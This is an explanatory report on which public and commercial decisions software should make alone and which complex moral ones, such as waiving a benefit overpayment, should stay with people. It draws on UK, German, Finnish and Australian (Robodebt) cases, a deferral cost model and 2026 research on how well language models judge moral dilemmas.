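# Machines as advisers, humans as decision makers: routine choices and moral ones

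## What the arrangement proposes

Public offices, hospitals, banks and courts use software both to make decisions and to help people make them. Under a common proposal, machines would make the routine decisions and supply facts and suggestions for the rest. Complex moral decisions would be left to people, by law if necessary.

The British benefits system already works somewhat like this. The Department for Work and Pensions pays the State Pension, and a claim depends mostly on a person's age and record of contributions. In a post about its staff awards, the Civil Service (2021) reported that 75% of the people the department invited to claim did so online, up from 25% in 2018, and that software could award and pay 60% of new online claims without an official. Together, the figures suggest that a little under half of the people invited could get a pension without anyone reading their claim.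 They come from a prize-winning team describing its own work, and they cover speed and volume but not how often the software got a pension wrong.

The department also claims back money it has paid by mistake. Suppose it has overpaid a mother for two years through its own error. She has spent the money on rent and food, one of her children is seriously ill, and any repayment would come out of the grocery budget. The department may recover the debt, but a caseworker can waive it. DWP's *Benefit overpayment recovery* (2017, last updated in May 2025) sets strict rules for staff. According to *Recovery action*, an advice page from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a waiver needs exceptional circumstances and "very specific and compelling grounds", and the guidance mentions financial hardship and the welfare of the family.

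Northern Ireland's benefits department has its own list of factors to weigh in overpayment cases. Law Centre NI's *Overpayments In Social Security* (2023) lists among them whether the claimant relied on the money to their detriment, whether the department meant them to have it, whether they can show that they got no benefit from it, and any other factor the decision maker considers relevant. No programmer can write a rule for "any other factor" as they could for an age or a contribution record.

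The invented mother has real counterparts. ITV News' *The DWP is chasing the poorest for millions of pounds* (2023) followed one of them, K, who took the department to court. It also found that the department rarely waives a debt and that very few people ask it to. A caseworker may therefore have full power to waive debts but rarely be asked to use it.

### Three separate claims

The proposal combines three claims, and people who accept one of them often reject another:

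1. Machines are reliable enough to make routine decisions.
2. Machines are too limited to make complex moral decisions.
3. Regulation can keep people in charge of complex moral decisions.

In this report, a routine decision is one that settled rules and recorded facts determine, so that two competent officials would reach the same result. The pension award is an example. Reliability in such cases depends largely on how often the software pays the wrong sum, compared with the clerks before it. But the software also has to recognise cases that are not routine, such as a claimant with two surnames and twenty years of work abroad, and pass them to an official. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers it a myth that systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About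 Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Most systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond them.

In a complex moral decision, morally relevant considerations conflict and no agreed rule ranks them. The waiver is such a decision because public funds, the department's own fault and the sick child all count, and reasonable caseworkers could differ over how much. The claim that machines are too limited to make these decisions may be true one year and false a few years later, and anyone who makes it should explain what the limitation is and how a test would reveal it. Some people want a human decision maker for a different reason. They would want a person to answer for the waiver even if a machine weighed every consideration flawlessly.

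A law can easily put an official's name on a decision, but it is harder to ensure that the official actually decides anything. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, asked whether a person's mere presence in the process brings accountability or is largely symbolic. In a checklist on human oversight, the EDPS (2026) says that how well oversight works depends on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. It adds that processing that puts people's rights at high risk needs more formal and robust checks than low-risk processing. This position is more modest than the third claim because it treats a legal duty as only the first step.

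The claims matter more in combination than individually. If machines are unfit for moral decisions and regulation fails to keep people in charge, machines will make those decisions badly and people will merely sign off on them. If machines turn out to be good at moral decisions and regulation works, the law will reserve for people some decisions that machines would make better.

### The terms

With *decision support*, a machine supplies facts, predictions, options or a recommendation, and a person decides. A caseworker might see the family's income, the history of the debt and the outcome of similar requests on one screen, then decide for herself. An *automated decision* takes effect without a person judging the individual case, as when the pension software awards and pays a claim. The decision is still automated if a person supervises the system, and Fox Rothschild's summary lists the opposite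 view as another myth.

*Human in the loop* means that a person must act before each decision takes effect. For example, a waiver does not go through until a caseworker signs it. *Human on the loop* means that the machine decides by default while a person watches and can step in. For example, software releases the day's payments, and an official can stop one that looks odd. If the person does nothing, decisions take effect only when the human is on the loop.

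Requiring a person to sign off on a machine's advice can add a great deal or almost nothing. Wagner et al. (2025), in an editorial on human participation in automated decisions, ask what options the person has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and how far she is accountable and liable for the result. They want human input to be more than rubber-stamping. One obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a caseworker with forty requests on her list might see "refuse" at the top of the screen and sign without opening the letter from the child's doctor.

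A *large language model* (LLM), such as the model behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on text that answers in text. Unlike the pension software, which follows rules written for pensions, an LLM will respond to questions nobody wrote a rule for, so a caseworker could paste in the mother's letter and ask what a fair decision would be.

### A forecast from 2022

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center surveyed experts in technology and policy. They asked whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that, of the 540 who responded, 56% expected that they would not be and 44% that they would.

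The split is weak evidence about expert opinion. The researchers emailed more than 10,000 people, let them pass the link on, and took whoever answered. Of those who gave a location, 73% were in North America. Anderson and Rainie call the exercise nonscientific and warn against projecting its results onto anyone else. They also describe the 44% in one place as agreeing that people will have control and in another as those who "hope or expect" it, so the figure may include people who hoped for control without predicting it. The question doesn't quite match the proposal either. It is about people's control over decisions in their own lives, whereas a waiver is a decision that an official makes about somebody else.

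The written explanations from 342 respondents are more useful. Jon Lebkowsky, who runs the digital consultancy Polycot Associates, came close to stating the proposal. He expected developers to concentrate on decision support where the consequences were critical. Machines might take over decisions about cosmetics or which market to enter, but people would not fully hand over choices that affect life and health. He reasoned that nobody knows all the parameters of good judgement and that AI would always have a limited grasp of tone, nuance and priority.

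Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade laws would set high standards of human oversight for AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety, and that systems that fell short would be shut down. The first part has begun to come true with the European Union's adoption of its AI Act, but the shutdowns depend on enforcement. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, doubted that people would oversee such systems well. She wrote that research on human factors shows people become lazy about watching over technology, trust it too much, and fail to see when they need to be more involved.

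Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet, but the technology has changed a good deal since the respondents wrote. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the canvassing closed. LLMs now answer open moral questions at length, and AI programs called agents carry out long, multi-step tasks on their own. These changes have weakened Lebkowsky's argument more than Roff's, because he relied on the limits of machines, which can now do more. Roff's argument rests on the limits of the people supervising them, and a tired supervisor has less reason to check a machine's work when the machine is more fluent.

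### Which decisions the experts kept for people

The organisers also asked which key decisions should require direct human input. Most of those who answered in any detail wanted some decisions to require it, but they differed on which ones and why, as five of the answers in Anderson and Rainie show.

| Respondent | Left largely to machines | Kept for people | Ground for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
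| Raymond Perrault, computer scientist | Recommendations; simple investment choices | Weapons; life-and-death health decisions; which house to buy | How likely an error is and how much it would cost |
| Steven Sloman, cognitive scientist | Sports rulings; reading a radiology image; grading essays; whether a roof needs replacing | Going to war; voting; buying a dishwasher | Uncertainty about outcomes or disagreement about values |
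| Jenny Davis, sociologist | Sorting résumés; driverless vehicles | Medicine; judicial sentencing; grading essays | Subjective, high-stakes work that needs expert knowledge |
| Neil McLachlan, consultant | When to service a car; some rail traffic management | Life-and-death matters | The stakes |
| Erhardt Graeff, researcher on civic technology | The vast majority of decisions | Whether to help someone at their most vulnerable | The need for compassion and insight |

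Sloman and Davis disagreed about essay grading. Sloman treated it as routine, though he expected a class divide in which public schools grade by machine and expensive private schools do not. Davis thought people would keep doing it. Sloman's list is also odd in places. It assigns the decision about a new roof to the machine and leaves the one about a new dishwasher to the householder, although the roof costs far more and both decisions depend on wear, price and taste. He may have meant that an inspection can settle whether a roof is sound, but the example still shows how much the sorting depends on how someone describes the decision.

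High stakes are a poor guide to moral difficulty. An unnamed telecommunications policy expert pointed to anti-lock brakes, which act faster than a driver can and which, the expert believed, drivers usually cannot switch off. Lives depend on these brakes, yet hardly anyone wants a person in the loop. Waiving a few hundred pounds usually puts no one's life at risk, but the decision is far harder to reduce to a rule. Perrault's test would involve people where errors have serious consequences, which is close to how the EDPS matches oversight to risk. Graeff's would have the indebted mother deal with a person, because he had social services in mind. He cited the writer Virginia Eubanks, who has described how automating decisions about whom to help made them less humane.

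A few respondents thought moral decisions in particular would need people. Gary Arlen, a communications consultant, wrote that moral and ethical decisions would need human input, though politics might restrict the choices. Kunle Olorundare of the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter expected machines to take over most decisions, even key ones in engineering design and finance. He expected people to handle the ethical issues in engineering because these call for arguments for and against. LLMs can now produce such arguments on request, so his reason needs restating. Weighing the arguments might still require a person, but whether models can do this needs to be tested.

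Henry Brady, a political scientist at Berkeley, predicted that defining "key decisions" precisely would take a lot of work, and he named bail and parole as clear examples. Andre Brock of Georgia Tech objected that people associate the phrase with choices like buying a home or choosing a career. The decisions that matter, he wrote, are often banal ones that others make about them, such as whether a police officer pulls over a Black driver in a new car. Humans already make that decision, and Brock was uneasy about how they make it. His example is evidence against sorting decisions by how weighty they look, and it raises doubts about relying on human involvement as the safeguard.

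Other respondents doubted that any dividing line would hold. Tom Wolzein, an inventor and media executive, expected cost-cutting to remove the human even from systems with a button for human intervention, unless legislators passed laws and enforced them. He added that a careful, ethical person can still decide wrongly when AI has prepared all her information. Adam Nagy of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said human review can fail because the reviewer approves whatever the machine recommends, or because she follows it only when it suits her biases. But he denied that automation was the root cause, since any unaccountable system that does not monitor its effects on people's rights carries the same risks.

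Other respondents wanted people to decide less. Marcus Foth, a professor of informatics in Queensland, thought that, given the state of the planet, it would be good if the humans now in control no longer were by 2035. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University nearly reversed the proposal. He expected individuals to keep a large say in their personal choices, with AI advisers tuned to their values, but to gladly hand public policy to machines once they felt fairly sure that the machines were no more biased than human policymakers.

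Micah Altman, a social scientist at MIT, shared Wolzein's expectation but was less troubled by it. He wrote that people might keep final authority over the most prominent decisions, but that nearly all their information would be machine-made scores and summaries, leaving them little to do except flag obvious anomalies or add noise. Algorithms often do better than the human systems they replace, at least in the respects that are easiest to measure. That qualification matters more for a waiver than for a pension payment. In principle, an auditor can also rerun and trace an automated decision in far more detail than a caseworker's, although Altman thought the methods for doing so still needed substantial improvement.

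## Which decisions are routine

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the American social scientist Herbert Simon separated programmed decisions from nonprogrammed ones. An organisation makes a programmed decision by following an existing procedure, such as reordering paper when the stock falls below ten boxes. It has no procedure for a nonprogrammed decision, such as whether to close a factory, so someone has to think the problem through from the start. Simon treated the two as ends of a scale.

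Programmed decisions are easy to teach. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, someone new who is given the rules and criteria will reach a good decision. A pensions official could train a newcomer this way to award a State Pension. She could also teach the factors to weigh before waiving a debt, but two trainees who had learned them perfectly might still disagree about the mother with the sick child.

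Routine decisions usually come up often, but frequency is a poor guide to whether a decision is routine. Immigration officials decide large numbers of asylum applications, yet a 2022 Finnish proposal to automate some immigration decisions excluded asylum. According to IEU Monitoring, a news service, it did so because each application raises a range of issues that an official has to examine individually and consider together.

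### Four tests

*Programmed Decisions*, a Fresno State handout, combines three other tests of whether a decision is routine: the organisation has set the rules in advance, the information is readily available, and the decision has a small impact. A fourth test, useful to anyone designing an automated system, is whether people can find and undo an error. Each of these tests sometimes gives the wrong result.

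A rule can dictate the outcome of a decision and still require judgment about whether it applies. Suppose a statute obliges an authority to refuse a permit if a "prevailing public interest" stands against it. Once the authority finds such an interest, it must refuse, and a court can review the finding. But to make that finding, someone has to weigh the public interest against the applicant's. *Germany*, a chapter on automated public administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), gives this phrase as an example of a legal concept that leads to a fixed result but exceeds what algorithms can do.

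Complete records don't make a decision routine either. Even if the benefits department holds every relevant fact about the overpaid mother, including the date of her child's diagnosis, a caseworker must still decide how much each one counts. Records can also omit an important fact. When German lawmakers introduced fully automated decisions in 2017, they added a duty to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss.

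Whether a decision can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is routine. An official who wrongly refuses a waiver can grant it next month, but that doesn't make her decision easier to reduce to a rule. On German motorways, algorithms set some speed limits in real time, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that these limits can count in law as administrative orders. Nobody can undo a wrong limit for a driver who has already passed the sign, but the decision is still routine if traffic measurements and a fixed formula settle it.

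Like anti-lock brakes, those limits are routine despite the high stakes. Conversely, a decision may not be routine even when it hardly matters to the firm making it. The Fresno State handout's example of a programmed decision is what to do about employees who regularly come to work late. A manager might send a written warning after the third late arrival in a month. But suppose one latecomer is a father whose disabled son's school opens at nine. The manager now has to choose between treating everyone alike and allowing for the father's circumstances, and a warning could contribute to him losing his job.

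A decision is routine when it passes both of the first two tests. The rule must settle the answer without further weighing, and the records must contain every fact the rule needs. Stakes and reversibility affect how much checking a routine decision deserves.

### The line in German and Finnish law

Lawmakers in Germany and Finland have had to define routine decisions in terms that officials and courts can apply. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

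Discretion is freedom to choose what to do once the facts are clear. A caseworker has it if she may waive a debt but does not have to. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether a legal condition holds, such as whether a candidate's oral examination was good enough to pass. The decision whether to waive the mother's debt would fail the German test because of discretion alone.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report only a few practical examples so far of fully automated decisions under the section, namely broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. Lawmakers put the permission for fee notices in a separate provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*. Its single sentence lets the regional broadcaster automate its notices and repeats the condition about discretion and assessment.

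The boundary is less clear than the wording suggests. Sometimes an official has discretion in law but only one lawful option in practice, and an automated decision may then be lawful. The case is harder when an authority adopts internal guidelines that limit its own discretion. For example, a benefits department could tell its staff to waive any debt under £2,000 if the debtor has a seriously ill child. Software could then grant the waiver by checking two recorded facts. The people who drafted the guideline would have made the moral decision once for every family, including families they had never thought of.

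The German tax code sets a looser test, permitting automation unless there is a reason for officials to handle the individual case. The code for social benefits has similar wording. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider these provisions more adaptable as technology improves. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 goes further, relying more on safeguards than on the kind of decision being automated. It drops the restrictions of section 35a and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings offline.

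Finland's parliament took a different approach in an amendment that came into force on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance based on the applicable law.

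Under the German section, the test is how much freedom the law gives the official, whereas under the Finnish one it is what the particular matter contains. In Finland, software could therefore decide one pension claim while an official decides the one with twenty years of work abroad, even though both fall under the same statute. The Finnish rule also lets an authority split a decision between an official and software. A caseworker could judge that the mother's hardship justifies waiving half her debt, and software could then calculate the new balance and issue the decision.

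Finnish authorities have to identify the claims that a person needs to handle. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, refers matters that need further investigation or individual assessment to an official, and it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* also describes referring a matter to a person when it does not meet the conditions for an automated decision.

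People can also demand a human decision afterwards. An individual must be able to ask the authority for a free review of an automated decision, unless the decision simply granted the person's own claim and affected no one else. Software generally may not decide the review. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has had an exception that lets software grant some requests for review, but only an official may refuse one. This protects claimants better than public funds, since someone who wrongly receives a favourable decision has little reason to complain.

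### Robodebt

In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used a simple calculation to claim back benefits, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the average with the income she had reported. If the figures differed and she did not produce evidence to explain why, she could receive a bill.

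For example, suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit while she studies for the other half. Her yearly income is 13,000 dollars, which averages 500 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, averaging makes it look as though the agency overpaid her by 200 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefit. She gets a bill for 2,600 dollars that she doesn't owe.

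The calculation seems to pass the first two tests. A rule fixed the answer, the income was on record, and any two officials who followed the instructions would have reached the same figure. But entitlement depended on what a person earned in a particular fortnight and, as an interviewee told LSJ, an Australian law journal, nobody can establish that from a yearly figure. The law was settled, but the agency's instruction departed from it, and the record lacked the fortnightly earnings that the law required. Officials who follow the same faulty instruction will also agree, so their agreement is a good sign of a routine decision only if they are applying the right rule.

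The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that officials had used income averaging before, but fairly seldom and usually by agreement with the recipient. In those cases, the official and the recipient had both judged the average to be a fair estimate. The agency removed that judgement when it automated the calculation. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a researcher who reported to the Commission explained that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely to hold for many people who do not work standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

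The scheme also raised the moral question of who should bear the risk of a wrong estimate, but nobody had to answer it to run the software. The scheme in effect placed that risk on people who depended on benefits by making them prove that they owed nothing. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the agency calculated and notified debts in the scheme's online phase, and debts based on incorrect data went out without review.

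The Commission's July 2023 report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the statutory rules for calculating income, according to a summary in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. By then the government had settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, so the errors proved reversible, at least on paper. But the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that opens the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

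A ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because averaging income involves no discretion. Finland's requirement that processing rules be based on the applicable law addresses the problem more directly, but somebody still has to compare the rule with the statute before the software applies it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the system as extremely rigid, since the rules staff had coded stayed in place until a person changed them.

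### What to hand over

Having a person review the decisions might not have prevented Robodebt's failure either. If the reviewer's job had been to confirm that the software had divided each income correctly, she could have approved the student's bill with a clear conscience. Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology, argues that people should settle which decisions to delegate to machines before they work out how to supervise the machines. In *Meaningful Human Control over Opaque Machines* (Robbins, 2020), he starts from the premise that people cannot delegate moral accountability to a machine.

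Robbins uses bank loans to distinguish routine decisions from moral ones. A machine that applies a bank's clear lending rules might be more consistent than a tired loan officer, and people at the bank chose the rules. But a machine that derives its own criteria from past loans in effect decides what counts as a good borrower, on grounds that nobody at the bank can read. Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because she can't tell whether those grounds are good.

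Robbins's argument is strongest for judgments that are hard to test, such as whether a bank was fair to refuse a loan. A critic could reply that people already take responsibility for things they cannot fully explain. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials to show that the drugs help. A bank could likewise test a lending model on thousands of past loans and answer for its record. Such tests require an agreed outcome, though, and fairness is much harder to measure than repayment.

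Robodebt shows that his line is not enough by itself. People had written the averaging rule and anyone could understand it, but someone still needed to ask whether it was lawful and fair before handing it to a machine.

### Applying a moral rule that people have set

Some decisions fall between awarding a pension and waiving a debt because they apply a moral rule that others have already chosen. For example, when a clothing company promises not to use forced labour, somebody has to check its suppliers. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this moral compliance and distinguish it from moral decision-making. They propose that AI enforce the existing rule without deciding whether forced labour is wrong, and they expect it to be more impartial and consistent than people with a conflict of interest.

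Their five experiments tested what people think of this arrangement, not how well AI enforces a rule. In the first four, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of ethical checks. They rated how willing they were to buy from the company or, for a bank, how appropriate the checks were and whether they would become customers. The companies using AI scored 0.3 to 1 point higher on seven-point scales. The largest gap was for the bank, at 5.24 against 4.21.

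Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the gap exists because people are more likely to suspect an executive than software of bending the rules for money. In their fourth experiment, they tested this by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. The gap should have disappeared for those participants, but it was about 0.3 points with or without the warning. Participants still attributed worse motives to the executive, so the explanation may still be right. They may also have preferred AI for another reason, such as a belief that software applies rules consistently.

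In the fifth experiment, 302 people in the United States compared a human and an AI directly by moving a slider towards whichever they thought would lead to more ethical outcomes. A score of 100 meant a full preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 among participants who considered the job of enforcing existing standards and 34.5 among those who considered the job of defining them. Even for enforcement, the average was close to an even split and slightly on the human side. These participants did not expect the AI to be more ethical, although other people in these studies were more willing to buy from a company that used AI for its checks.

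Moral compliance can also require moral judgment. Enforcement is routine in a clear case, such as a supplier on an agreed blacklist. But suppose an inspector finds that a factory keeps its migrant workers' passports in an office safe. The owner says the workers asked him to, and they confirm this while he is in the room. If the company's standard bans forced labour but does not mention passports, someone has to decide whether this counts as forced labour. Software would have to recognise this as a moral decision to pass the case to a person.

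### When to pass a case on

Deferral means that the machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Computer scientists call the task of training a system to do this learning to defer. The basic rule compares two expected costs. The machine should pass a case on when

machine's error risk × cost of an error > person's error risk × cost of an error + cost of review.

Suppose an error in a benefits office costs 100, a human review costs 4, and people get 3% of claims wrong. Sending a claim to a person then has an expected cost of 7, with 3 for possible errors and 4 for the review. The machine's expected cost is also 7 when its risk of error is 7%, so a claim should go to a person if the machine's risk of error on it is higher than that.

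Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims. Of these, 9,000 are straightforward, and the machine gets 1% of them wrong. The other 1,000 are unusual, perhaps because the claimant has changed her name or worked abroad, and the machine gets 20% of those wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors | Human reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 290 | 0 | 29,000 |
| People decide everything | 300 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
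| Machine passes on every odd claim | 120 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Machine mistakes half the odd claims for plain ones | 205 | 500 | 22,500 |

Machines and people make almost the same number of errors when working alone. Deferral cuts the number by more than half because each gets the claims it handles better. But the improvement over the machine alone falls by half if the machine detects only half of the odd claims. The unreliable handovers that the EDPS warns about would therefore reduce the main benefit of deferral.

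The machine could avoid missing odd claims by passing almost every claim to people, but that is expensive too. Wrongly keeping an odd claim costs an extra 13 on average, and needlessly passing on a plain one costs an extra 6. Even if the machine caught every odd claim, also passing on about 2,200 plain ones would wipe out the saving. When a claim could be either kind, the machine should pass it on if the chance that it is odd exceeds about 32%, because the machine's overall risk of error then exceeds 7%.

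German tax offices use more than software to find unusual returns. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that a return can reach an official because the risk management system flags it under confidential criteria, staff select it in a random check, or the taxpayer asks for attention in a special section of the form. Random checks are particularly useful because they can show how many unusual returns the software misses. A taxpayer's request can add facts that the software has no field for, but only if she realises her case is unusual.

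An office can also lose the information that marks a case as unusual. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, the government agency responsible for these payments, stop vulnerability flags on people's files from expiring automatically, and that staff contact the person before removing a flag. If a flag for serious mental illness lapses after a year, the software treats the claim as routine, although the person may be as ill as before.

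The example also assumes that people are equally good at both kinds of claim, but odd claims are often difficult for people too. If officials got 15% of them wrong, passing one on would cost 19, compared with 20 if the machine decided it, and the total cost would fall only from 29,000 to 28,000. An office would need to measure how its staff perform on the claims they would receive, since their average across all claims could be misleading.

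A single cost of 100 doesn't show who the error harms. Overpaying a claimant by £500 costs the public £500, while underpaying her by the same amount could leave her behind with the rent. The office could give the two errors different costs, but choosing the figures would itself be a moral decision. Totals also don't show how errors are distributed. A clerk's mistakes may be scattered across the population, whereas averaging repeatedly affected people with irregular earnings. Later expenses are also easy to omit. The outline of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists, among the scheme's economic costs, expert help to repair its failings, several inquiries, the class action settlement and the cancelled debts.

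The rule can't be applied to the mother's waiver request because there is no agreed correct answer against which to measure the machine's risk of error. A designer could train software to predict what most caseworkers would do, but the 7% threshold would then apply to the risk of departing from common practice, which might be too harsh. The office would have to send all waiver requests to a person because of the kind of decision they require, however confident the machine was.

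## Complex moral judgement and how well current models do it

Many people believe a machine could not judge the mother's waiver request well. Testing that belief requires looking closely at what a good caseworker does.

### One decision in five steps

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) splits moral judgement into five tasks that researchers can test separately. The tasks are noticing which facts matter, explaining why, deciding how much each one counts, reaching a verdict, and recognising what information is missing.

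Suppose the mother sends the department a three-page letter. She describes a broken boiler, her sister's wedding, a rude receptionist and a missed bus. She also mentions that her son began kidney treatment in March. When the payments started, she rang to ask whether they were too high, and an official told her they were correct.

The caseworker has to notice that the phone call and the son's treatment matter, while the wedding and the bus do not. The boiler matters if the mother spent the money on replacing it, but not as a complaint about the landlord.

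She then has to work out what reasons the facts give her. The phone call matters because the mother tried to put the mistake right and the department reassured her. One fact can support opposing reasons. Spending the money on rent makes it harder for the mother to repay, but it also means she received help that other claimants in her position did not get.

Weighing is harder because no rule sets how much public money a department should give up because it gave bad advice. The decision also has to fit the reasons. If a caseworker concludes that the department was at fault and that repayment would harm the child, but still recovers the full debt, the caseworker owes the mother an explanation. Some information is also missing, such as whether the department recorded the call. If a recording shows that the official warned her, the caseworker has to weigh everything again.

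Most tests of AI models cover only part of complex moral judgement. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of LLMs between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for a verdict. Only 23 tested whether models could tell which facts mattered, and only three tested whether they could recognise when they needed more information. In almost all the papers, the writer of the case had already picked out the relevant facts. In 52 papers, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, although Snoswell and colleagues point out that reasonable people often disagree about the right answer.

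### The argument from rules

One argument that machines cannot make complex moral decisions has two premises:

1. A machine can only apply rules that people have written for it.
2. Nobody can write rules that settle every moral case in advance.

Such rules are hard to write because they keep needing exceptions. An official might start with "waive the debt if the department caused the error". She would then need an exception for claimants who noticed the error and kept quiet, and an exception to that one for claimants who were too ill to report it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, sees the same difficulty in controlling AI agents with a list of rules. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he argues that agents will meet too many kinds of situation for any list to cover, and that any set of instructions will be incomplete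 and ambiguous.

The claim that machines only apply written rules is true of the pension software. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that until recently many people expected a moral machine to need either a moral theory written in code or a way of learning values from people's choices. But nobody programs an LLM with rules about waivers. It learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and its developer then adjusts it using examples and ratings of its answers. Some developers also write general principles in ordinary language, such as the "constitution" Anthropic uses for its Claude models. A model has to interpret these principles much as an official interprets guidance.

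A defender of the argument could reply that an LLM still follows rules, because it is a computer program that performs calculations. This changes the meaning of "rules" from instructions that a person could write down and read to calculations of any kind. LLMs do not depend on such instructions for their moral answers. They do follow rules in the broader sense, but people's failure to write down morality does not show that rules of that kind are impossible.

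The argument therefore fails against LLMs, but this does not show that they judge well. Robbins's objection to opaque machines also still applies, because nobody can simply read off the criteria a model learned in training.

### The argument from imitation

Another argument accepts that LLMs often give good moral answers but questions what those answers prove:

1. An LLM can give an acceptable moral answer by imitating the moral writing in its training text, without recognising and weighing what matters in the case.
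2. The answer can look the same either way.
3. Imitation is likely to fail in cases unlike those in the training text.

If an LLM is only imitating moral reasoning, good answers to familiar cases do not justify relying on it in unfamiliar ones. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them by recognising and weighing the relevant moral considerations. It calls the difficulty of telling competence from imitation the facsimile problem.

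Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that LLMs have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts have devised and the commentary on the answers. A model could therefore discuss the trolley problem well without understanding it. The paper recommends new cases designed to reveal when a model is guessing. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

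Haas and colleagues describe two further difficulties. One of them is moral multidimensionality, which means that a verdict depends on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose importance varies with the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if it protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A tester could change such details one at a time to see whether a model's verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

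Moral pluralism means that acceptable answers vary between cultures and areas of life. For example, one caseworker might expect the mother's parents to help her repay the debt, while a caseworker in another country might think the department has no right to consider their savings. A better test question cannot remove this disagreement. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper raises the possibility of a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures.

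Comparing a model's answers with public opinion does not solve the facsimile problem. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that tests often fail to distinguish: predicting how a population would answer a moral question, and deriving an answer validly from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant facts. A model could correctly predict that 70% of people would waive the mother's debt without being able to give a sound argument for waiving it, and it could give a sound argument for a result that most people reject.

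The imitation argument is weaker if it relies only on how LLMs learn. People also learn morality partly by copying others, and nobody concludes that they can't make moral judgements. The premise about unfamiliar cases is stronger, and researchers can test it. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he told UAB Reporter that future ones might.

*Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current LLMs lack it. Good answers alone could not prove that a model has these qualities. Whether a decision maker needs them is largely a question about accountability, which is separate from whether a model can notice and weigh the right facts.

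### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model 12 dilemmas from published research and asked it to do the five tasks. They also collected answers from 22 members of the public and kept the best one for each dilemma. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

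The researchers next prepared 12 new dilemmas from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time they also recruited professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers. The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from the public.

| Task | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing relevant facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
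| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a verdict | 1 better | No difference |
| Spotting missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

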